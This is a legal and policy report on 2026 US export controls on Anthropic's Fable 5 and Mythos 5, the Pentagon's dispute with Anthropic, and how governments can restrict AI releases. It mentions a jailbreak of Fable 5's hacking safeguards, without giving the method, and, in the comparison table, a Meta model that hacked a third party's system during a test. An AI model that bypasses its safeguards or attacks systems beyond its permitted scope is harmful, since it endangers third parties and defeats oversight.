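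The US government has instead tested Chinese models after they came out, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These tests can warn defenders about what attackers now have, but they come too late to delay the models' release.

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. An American company that had lost access to the strongest model could switch that week to a Chinese one that no government had reviewed before release. GLM-5.2 was less dangerous than Fable 5, though. CAISI rated its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model that stayed on sale throughout. K3's scores also trailed those of the leading American models.

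The comparison becomes harder to defend as open models improve. AISI estimated in July that they trail closed models by four to seven months. If that gap holds, an open model would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between August and November 2026. After that, the framework would exclude models about as capable as the ones that led officials to act in June.

### The cases side by side

The capability figures in the table come from different testers and set-ups, so they are not a ranking of the models. "None known" means no restriction or delay attributed to the government has become public.

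| Developer | Model | Evidence of capability | Government action | Legal force | Length of delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards | Licence required for foreign access, three days after release | Binding | 18 days until controls ended | Jailbreak; risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | Better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Anthropic | Same licence requirement | Binding | 14 days for listed US organisations; 18 until controls ended | Same as for Fable 5 |
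| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Sol: 73.5% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests; rated below Critical | Request for limited release; feedback on customers; CAISI testing | None known | 13 days from preview to general release | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Finds flaws, checks whether they are exploitable and writes patches | Early access | Voluntary | None known; Google limited access itself | None given by the government |
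| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests; rated Critical | Review before release | Voluntary | None known; OpenAI delayed parts of the work by several weeks | OpenAI: stronger safeguards needed |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Leading ability to find and fix critical flaws, according to Google | Early access | Voluntary | None known; 13 days of limited access | Google: safe release requires phases |
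| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No government result published | No public record | Unknown | None known | None published |
| xAI | Grok 4.8 | No government result published | No public record; CAISI agreement since May | Unknown | None known | None published |
| Meta | Unnamed model in development | Hacked a third party's system during a misconfigured test | No public record | Unknown | None known | None published |
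| Microsoft | No specific model identified | No government result published | No public record; CAISI agreement since May | Unknown | None known | None published |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests | CAISI testing after release | None | None | Not applicable |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (open weights planned at time of test) | Never ran arbitrary code in 41 ExploitBench tasks | Joint British and American testing after release | None | None | Not applicable |

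## Is there evidence that politics decided who was restricted?

There is good evidence that senior officials were hostile to Anthropic before June 2026, but much less that their hostility caused the export controls. Different outcomes for similar risks are enough to show uneven treatment. Proving a political motive also requires showing that officials would have treated a company differently if they'd had no quarrel with it. Evidence of this could include officials saying so, deciding before they had evidence of a risk, changing their reasons when challenged, or treating a friendlier company in the same position more leniently.

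Even comparing the outcomes is difficult. Fable 5 was already on sale and had a reported jailbreak when officials restricted it, so it didn't clearly pose the same risk as the unreleased GPT-5.6.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The hostility grew out of a contract negotiation. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare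 and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that endanger national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

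The government's response on 27 February went far beyond ending a contract. President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role complied with Trump's order, including the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

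The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth gave the order. It was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, and was dated 2 March, one business day after the order. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

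### Two courts and two explanations

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court heard the challenge to the Pentagon's use of a 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems by an adversary. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to its use of a broader procurement law from 2018.

Anthropic won first in California, where the court blocked the government's orders on 26 March, including Trump's instruction to other agencies. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* quotes the court's comment that the orders appeared "to be classic First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for protected speech. At that stage the court had decided only that Anthropic was likely to win. In its judgment on 27 August, it ruled that the government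 had retaliated unlawfully.

The court relied partly on the hostile posts and on the complaints about the press in Michael's memo. It also found no record that anyone at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's reasons changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The only reason left that was specific to Anthropic was distrust, which the court traced to the company's public criticism.

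The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law and upheld it on 25 September, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), two of the three judges held that the law covers a supplier that manipulates its product to deny the military its use, whatever the supplier's motive. They accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions". Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

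On retaliation, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands, although the California court has set aside the one under the older law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases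 since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and no decision on the petition was known by early December. Appeals of both rulings could last years.

A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a mortgage regulator had to stop using it or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. Retaliation explains those wider orders better. The California court had the fuller record on them, while the D.C. Circuit didn't need to account for them because it was reviewing the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

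### The case for a political motive in June

Neither court was ruling on the export controls, but the earlier dispute is relevant because some of the same people took part in both. Trump reportedly approved the June restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning and rejected Amodei's defence of the model, had announced in March that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The NSA, which reportedly confirmed Amazon's findings, is part of the Pentagon. The dispute was also ongoing. On 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation.

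Officials' remarks added to the suspicion. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and concludes that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Hegseth celebrated the export controls by writing of the Pentagon's own break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The post shows that he welcomed the company's trouble, but not that he caused it. Press accounts of the June calls name Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, none of whom is known to have made comparable insults.

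Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case, also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials worried about a capability would normally want to control every model that had it. The report of no such plans, published on 15 June, has so far proved literally correct, since no other developer is known to have received such a letter. But by 26 June officials had taken a milder step with the next comparable model, persuading OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

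The order of events is harder to interpret. In February Hegseth announced the punishment before his department wrote the reasons for it. In June Amazon's evidence came before the letter, which makes that decision look more genuine. But officials had reportedly been considering export controls before they heard about the jailbreak. They may have wanted an excuse to impose them, or the jailbreak may have seemed to confirm an earlier security worry.

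Officials' stated reasons also varied. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model, while other officials mostly talked about the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. In the Pentagon case, changing reasons counted heavily against the government because Michael had abandoned his main claim. The reasons given in June were compatible, since a jailbreak would make the model more useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a letter sent under export law would naturally focus on foreign users.

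Relations had also improved between March and June. The California court described talks on 17 April between Amodei and White House officials about working together on Mythos, which the NSA and NASA reportedly began using around that time. The court treated this cooperation as evidence that the government had never feared sabotage by Anthropic. It is also evidence against a continuous campaign to ruin the company, since a White House pursuing one would have had little reason to help bring Anthropic's most important new model into government use. Some officials may have wanted to cooperate while others still wanted to punish the company.

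### The case against a political motive

The restriction on OpenAI is the best evidence against a purely political explanation. OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon and had signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Officials who mainly wanted to punish an opponent and reward a friend had no obvious reason to restrict OpenAI's launch. They could have done it to look even-handed after the criticism of the Anthropic decision, but OpenAI had reportedly been working with officials on the release since before that decision, which makes that motive less likely.

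The complaint about Fable 5 came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and so an unlikely partner in a political attack on the company. But officials looking for a reason to act could still have used an honest report. Rasser argues that when the government acts on one company's unvalidated claims about another, it lets private interests decide public outcomes. That could produce selective treatment even under an administration with no political grudges.

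Officials also cited security evidence. The Pentagon case is a reason not to take such claims on trust, since officials there did not support their most alarming claim when asked for proof. But the June evidence had better support. It came from outside the government, a specialist agency reportedly checked it, and Anthropic accepts that its safeguards should have blocked the requests. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, officials overestimated what the jailbreak added, but they could have done so without any political motive.

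The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a new classifier and promised closer cooperation. By contrast, Hegseth called his February decision "final", and the Pentagon's exclusion has no end date. An official who wanted to damage Anthropic permanently would hardly have approved the return of both models within three weeks. Still, the timing does not prove that the new classifier persuaded officials. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

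### Explanations that need no motive

The timing of the releases explains much of the difference between the letter and the request. Fable 5 was the first model of its class on general sale, and it was released before officials had worked out how to implement the June executive order. They could ask OpenAI to limit a launch that had not yet happened, but Fable 5 was already in use, so they had to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. When that failed, their only remaining option was a binding order. Rasser argues that the government used a blunt remedy because it had no proportionate one. By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had also seen that a company that argued could receive a binding order.

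The jailbreak is another difference, since no outside company is known to have reported a similar problem with GPT-5.6 to the White House before its launch. But OpenAI's safeguards were not necessarily better. GPT-5.6 Sol refused little more than half of the prohibited hacking requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, and it still went on general release. It plainly would not have met the demand for unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly made of Anthropic in June, but they had dropped that demand before Fable 5 returned.

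Officials' main explanation was a lack of trust in Anthropic. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the export controls. According to the same report, people in the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging on a deeper level. A government can reasonably be stricter with a company that it thinks won't fix a dangerous fault. If OpenAI had cooperated and Anthropic had not, different treatment would have been defensible even for identical models.

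Whether distrust is a neutral reason depends on its source. The government also relied on distrust in the Pentagon case, and the California court found that it arose from Anthropic's public criticism. The June explanation is better because it refers to Anthropic's response when officials raised a specific problem. But some of these officials had watched Anthropic defy the Pentagon in February and then sue the government. When Amodei argued on 12 June that the bypass was narrow, they may have been quicker to interpret this as a refusal than if another chief executive had said it. Politics could have influenced the decision in this way even if no one intended to retaliate.

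No developer on good terms with the administration has had a model as capable as Fable 5 on sale and disputed a reported jailbreak, so the best comparison is unavailable. The closest case critics have raised is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, Branch (2026) argued that federal agencies kept adopting Grok despite warnings about its safeguards. He cites an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of people without their consent over a few days around the turn of the year, including tens of thousands depicting children. Soon afterwards, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

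Branch, who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, makes a fair case that the government did not apply its own purchasing standards strictly to xAI. But this tells us little about June, because the harm was of a different kind and the government was deciding whether to buy a model, not whether the public could use one. Nobody has shown that Grok could hack as well as Fable 5 at the time.

### What could happen, and what happened with tariffs

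Some of the most serious accusations are hypothetical. Besides its example of partisan early access, the Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the rival. It also suggests that an administration could secretly make a model's release depend on the model's answers. No evidence has come to light that any of these things has happened.

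Concerns about uneven treatment are plausible because officials have already influenced who gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Evidence can partly answer how likely officials are to abuse such discretion, and researchers have studied this question in another area of trade policy.

From July 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually covering almost all of the $550 billion in annual US imports from China. Companies could apply for temporary exemptions, and the Office of the US Trade Representative decided each application. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied whether political connections affected those decisions. They combined the results of applications from public companies with campaign finance reports and corporate filings. According to *Reason* magazine, the sample contained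 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, or 14.6%.

According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), $35,000 in donations to Republicans from a company's political action committee and executives raised the company's probability of approval by 3.9 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. SupplyChainBrain reports approval rates of 18.5% for companies that had given significant amounts to Republicans and 11.2% for those that had given mainly to Democrats. The Republican figure is exactly 3.9 points above the average, so it is probably the study's estimate for a $35,000 donor rather than a raw approval rate.

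The lower approval rate for Democratic donors is hard to explain by access to officials alone. Political contacts can help a company innocently, by giving it more chances to explain its case, but a donation to Democrats wouldn't make that case any harder to understand. Fotak and colleagues conclude that their findings point to a quid pro quo between politicians and firms. A separate study by Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg, *Section 301 and politics*, also found a partisan pattern, with the probability of approval 10% higher where a county's Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher.

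Politics was one of several factors. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues report that officials also favoured applications that met the stated criteria, and that lobbying helped. They note that their findings cover only one administration. Companies also choose whom to donate to, so donors may differ from other applicants in ways the researchers could not fully measure.

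The study is also limited as a comparison with AI review. Tariff exemptions were thousands of small commercial favours, while the decision on Fable 5 was a single, highly visible security measure that reportedly needed the president's approval. Campaign donations also differ from a public quarrel over military contracts. But in both systems, officials have wide discretion to give companies something valuable. Fotak and colleagues conclude that federal institutions do not prevent an administration from using tariff exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents. Nothing known about the AI framework suggests that it has stronger protections.

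AI review also has far too few cases for a similar study. Detecting a gap between approval rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² decisions in each group. If officials favoured one group of AI developers as strongly as the Trade Representative's office favoured Republican donors over Democratic ones, with rates of 18.5% and 11.2%, a study would need about 370 decisions per group. The government has issued one known binding order against a frontier model, and only a few developers make such models. Most AI reviews are also secret, whereas outsiders could study the tariff exemptions because the government published the applications and its decisions. A study of so few cases could detect only a much larger bias, and proof of a smaller one would have to come from documents or witnesses.

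### How far the evidence supports each claim

There is good evidence that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but not that the difference was unjustified. That depends on what the jailbreak exposed and how Anthropic responded to the warning, and the key evidence on both is secret or disputed.

There is a strong case that the government was retaliating against Anthropic in February and March when it imposed a ban across federal agencies and tried to stop contractors from dealing with the company. The case is weaker for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own systems. Courts have disagreed about that decision, and Anthropic is still seeking a rehearing.

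That history makes a political motive in June more plausible but doesn't establish one. There is little available evidence that officials invented a security problem to hurt Anthropic. More plausibly, they had a real concern, and existing hostility made them quicker to act and less willing to listen. No published document shows that they would have given another company more than 90 minutes.

There is no evidence that the claims about partisan access and favoured investments describe what has happened. They are still reasonable warnings, given how much discretion officials have and what Fotak and colleagues found when officials had similar discretion over tariffs.

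## What laws let a government hold back a model, and can a developer contest it?

No American statute gives the government a general power to stop a company from releasing an AI model. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export law, which lets officials require a licence before a company sends sensitive items or knowledge to foreigners. Copying controlled weights to a server abroad is clearly an export, but it is doubtful whether letting a Canadian type a question into a chatbot counts as one. A developer that wants a court to settle that question has to get around a provision that exempts export decisions from most judicial review.

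### The export statute and the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as instructions for making an advanced chip.

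Many controls depend on a public list of sensitive items, so an exporter can check in advance whether it needs a licence, but an is-informed letter can cover items that are not listed. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule behind the June letter lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters concerned sales to specific customers and often preceded a public rule; the letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreign national worldwide.

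Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two provisions, including the military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the regulations. This rule requires officials to show that the risk is unacceptable, but they don't have to prove that a foreign spy has used a model. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the rule concerns certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department also used it against people from everywhere else, and notes that the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

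Officials can reasonably argue that a ban on only Chinese and Russian users of Fable 5 would have been easy to evade. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, and an intelligence service can open an account in the name of a company in a friendly country. This is a form of diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through a permitted one. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew which organisations were using it. It is weaker still for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom Lutnick exempted from the Mythos 5 controls two weeks later.

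The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, such as informing a person that a licence is required, so it suits a letter to a single company. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that the letter needed no interagency review. That may be right under the military-intelligence rule, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless an earlier process had identified models like these.

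### Model weights

Export law fits model weights best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Sending controlled weights to a server abroad is an export. Giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco can also be an export under the deemed-export rule, which covers technology and source code and treats a release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

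The Biden administration tried to put the weights of advanced models on the control list in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. In June 2026 the department therefore had no listed control on weights and had to use more general powers.

The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, while covering source code, the readable version that programmers write. Weights are billions of numbers that people can't read, so a developer could argue that they are closer to object code. If a court agreed, the company's foreign staff in the United States could work with the weights without a licence, although sending the weights abroad would still be an export. The department would probably reply that weights are technology, not software. No court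 is known to have decided the question.

A control on weights would have done little to reduce the danger officials described in June, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have helped fix the safeguards.

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. But Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the software behind it, and had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. A developer that lets anyone download its weights has a much stronger claim to the exemption. Officials can therefore use export law more easily against a company that keeps its weights private than against one that has published an equally dangerous model. To restrict an open-weight model,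 they would have to act before its release.

### Access to a hosted model

The government's argument is weakest where the letter treats using a model over the internet as a release of the model. BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote software. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website, under which letting a foreign customer use software in the cloud is not an export, as long as nobody transfers technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.

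Many members of Congress also seem to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The bill was still pending when the department sent its letter. BIS's own opinions make it harder for the government to argue that the bill would only confirm a power the agency already had, as bills sometimes do.

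The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic could hardly dismiss this risk, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this to its models. The advisory opinions also date from years before anyone could copy a leading chatbot by questioning it.

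Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, yet the regulations don't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't count there, it arguably shouldn't count for a hosted model. The analogy is imperfect, because distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing a program. But distillation takes many queries, which a developer can limit or monitor, so it is a poor reason to shut out people who ask only a few. Distillation is also a risk for every leading hosted model, including the OpenAI models that foreigners could still use without a licence.

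### Individual outputs

Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. The export regulations cover certain equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, and information necessary to develop or use those items can itself count as technology. If a model gives such information to a user abroad, the user has clearly received it, and the developer would have exported it much as an engineer would by emailing it.

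This theory matches the government's concern about jailbreaks but not the letter, which required a licence for the two models by name. The letter did not mention outputs or identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the models have not yet given look like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

Most of what people asked Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking, so officials would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. They would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the controlled answers. Whether the safeguards could do so was the main factual dispute in June. The content of each answer also matters, because published information is generally exempt. Anthropic said the flaws Amazon's researchers found were already known, but specialists may know of a flaw that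 nobody has published.

BIS could have written a rule for all developers under its existing powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a holding category called 0Y521. Every developer could then check its model against the same description.

### Emergency economic powers

The president could also try using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind many American sanctions. It covers a wide range of dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. In that respect, it suits a hosted model better than export law does.

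However, the Berman Amendment to that law protects "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. An existing emergency order on information technology would also be hard to use, because it targets imports connected with foreign adversaries, not worldwide exports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review concludes that this route would have an even weaker legal basis than export law.

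### What a court can review

Federal agencies normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires public notice and comment for many new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the 2018 export statute exempts the Commerce Department's export functions from both, with a few exceptions. An earlier export law had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable". In its Recommendation 91-2, the Conference called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress included one in the 2018 statute.

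The exemption is a serious obstacle for a company that complains of unequal treatment. An agency that treats similar companies differently without a good explanation may have acted arbitrarily, and a court can overturn its decision for that reason without finding a bad motive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was both arbitrary and retaliatory. Anthropic could not have challenged the export letter as arbitrary.

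A company can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed. The challenger generally has to show that the agency defied a specific prohibition, so showing that the department misread the word "export" may not be enough. Anthropic's ultra vires claim failed in California, though the company won on almost everything else.

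Some trade lawyers expect more arguments over whether courts can review such measures. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported on a government notice that treated trade controls as a foreign-affairs function outside the Administrative Procedure Act. One lawyer thought a judge might reply, "It's my call." The notice matters less for export controls, which have their own exemption from the Act.

Companies have more rights when the government tries to punish them. ACUS noted that under the earlier law, a company accused of a violation could have a formal hearing and then go to court. The 2018 act also makes an exception for penalty procedures. A developer might therefore get its fullest hearing by ignoring the letter and contesting the penalty, but few executives would risk it because a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

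### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion said it had lost the main tool it used to develop its products overnight and could never catch up in such a fast-moving market. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

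Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the export statute because remote use of a model is not a release, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. Some of Legion's developers were in Canada, so the case could have tested whether using an American model from abroad is an export. The object-code exclusion would have been little help to those developers because it applies to releases inside the United States.

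The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Courts can sometimes hear a challenge to a measure that officials have withdrawn but might impose again, so this did not automatically end the case. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The firm did not say whether Legion could sue again. No court is known to have ruled on the department's theory, so BIS can try to use it against another developer.

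### Retaliation and fair procedure

A developer's most promising challenge is a constitutional claim, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress clearly said so. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech was a cause of that action. In California, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway, not just that it could have.

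The D.C. Circuit accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that excluding the company from the Pentagon's supply chain was serious, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the court reasoned that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025 despite the company's public views on safety, and acted only when the contract talks failed. The dissenting judge did not decide the First Amendment question.

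Causation would also be hard to prove in a case against the June export letter, because Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act that had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions. The California court distinguished the Pentagon case from *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which hostile remarks in a sheet of talking points did not undermine an order with a legitimate security purpose. The export letter looks more like that order than like Hegseth's angry posts. Anthropic would need evidence that officials would have handled the same jailbreak differently at a company that had not criticised them.

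Anthropic would also have to identify the speech it was being punished for. In discussing the Pentagon dispute, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that refusing a government demand is not speech, even when the refusal is principled. If officials restricted Fable 5 because Anthropic refused to take it down, the company would face the same objection.

In one respect, though, Anthropic would have a better case than it had in the D.C. Circuit, because the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to regulate what a company sells to everyone else. The California court refused to apply the more lenient test for government contractors to measures that went well beyond the government's own contracts. An export ban is regulation, so that test should not apply to it either.

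Judges give officials considerable latitude on national security, but they don't have to accept every claim. The California court cited the Supreme Court's statement that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". It was sceptical of the Pentagon partly because officials had described Claude as essential to national security days before calling its maker a threat. In June officials could cite a specific jailbreak, so a court would probably defer to them more.

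Anthropic could also argue that the government gave it no fair chance to respond. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process when the government takes away a protected interest, and the California court held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the Pentagon's measures took effect. The D.C. Circuit found no violation under the other procurement law, because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it. That law allows officials to delay notice when there is an urgent national security need. A court reviewing the export letter would therefore have to decide whether the threat was urgent enough to justify 90 minutes' notice, and Anthropic's evidence that other models found the same flaws would suggest it was not.

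### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A government that licenses expression in advance must generally set clear standards and short deadlines, and give applicants prompt access to a court. The June letter would probably not meet those conditions.

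A developer would first have to persuade the court that the government had restricted speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which an appeals court panel ruled that requiring an export licence for encryption source code was a prior restraint. That ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court decided again.

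Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code, because programmers can't read them to learn what someone else was thinking. A model's answers are easier to defend, since they are mostly words that people want to read. The government would say it was controlling what an exploit does rather than what it expresses. That argument would be fairly convincing for working attack code, but much less so for a ban that also stopped people from using Fable 5 to write essays.

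### Informal coercion

OpenAI's case was different because the White House only asked it to limit GPT-5.6. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused a New York regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to drop it for its support of gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that officials may try to persuade companies but may not use threats against them to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

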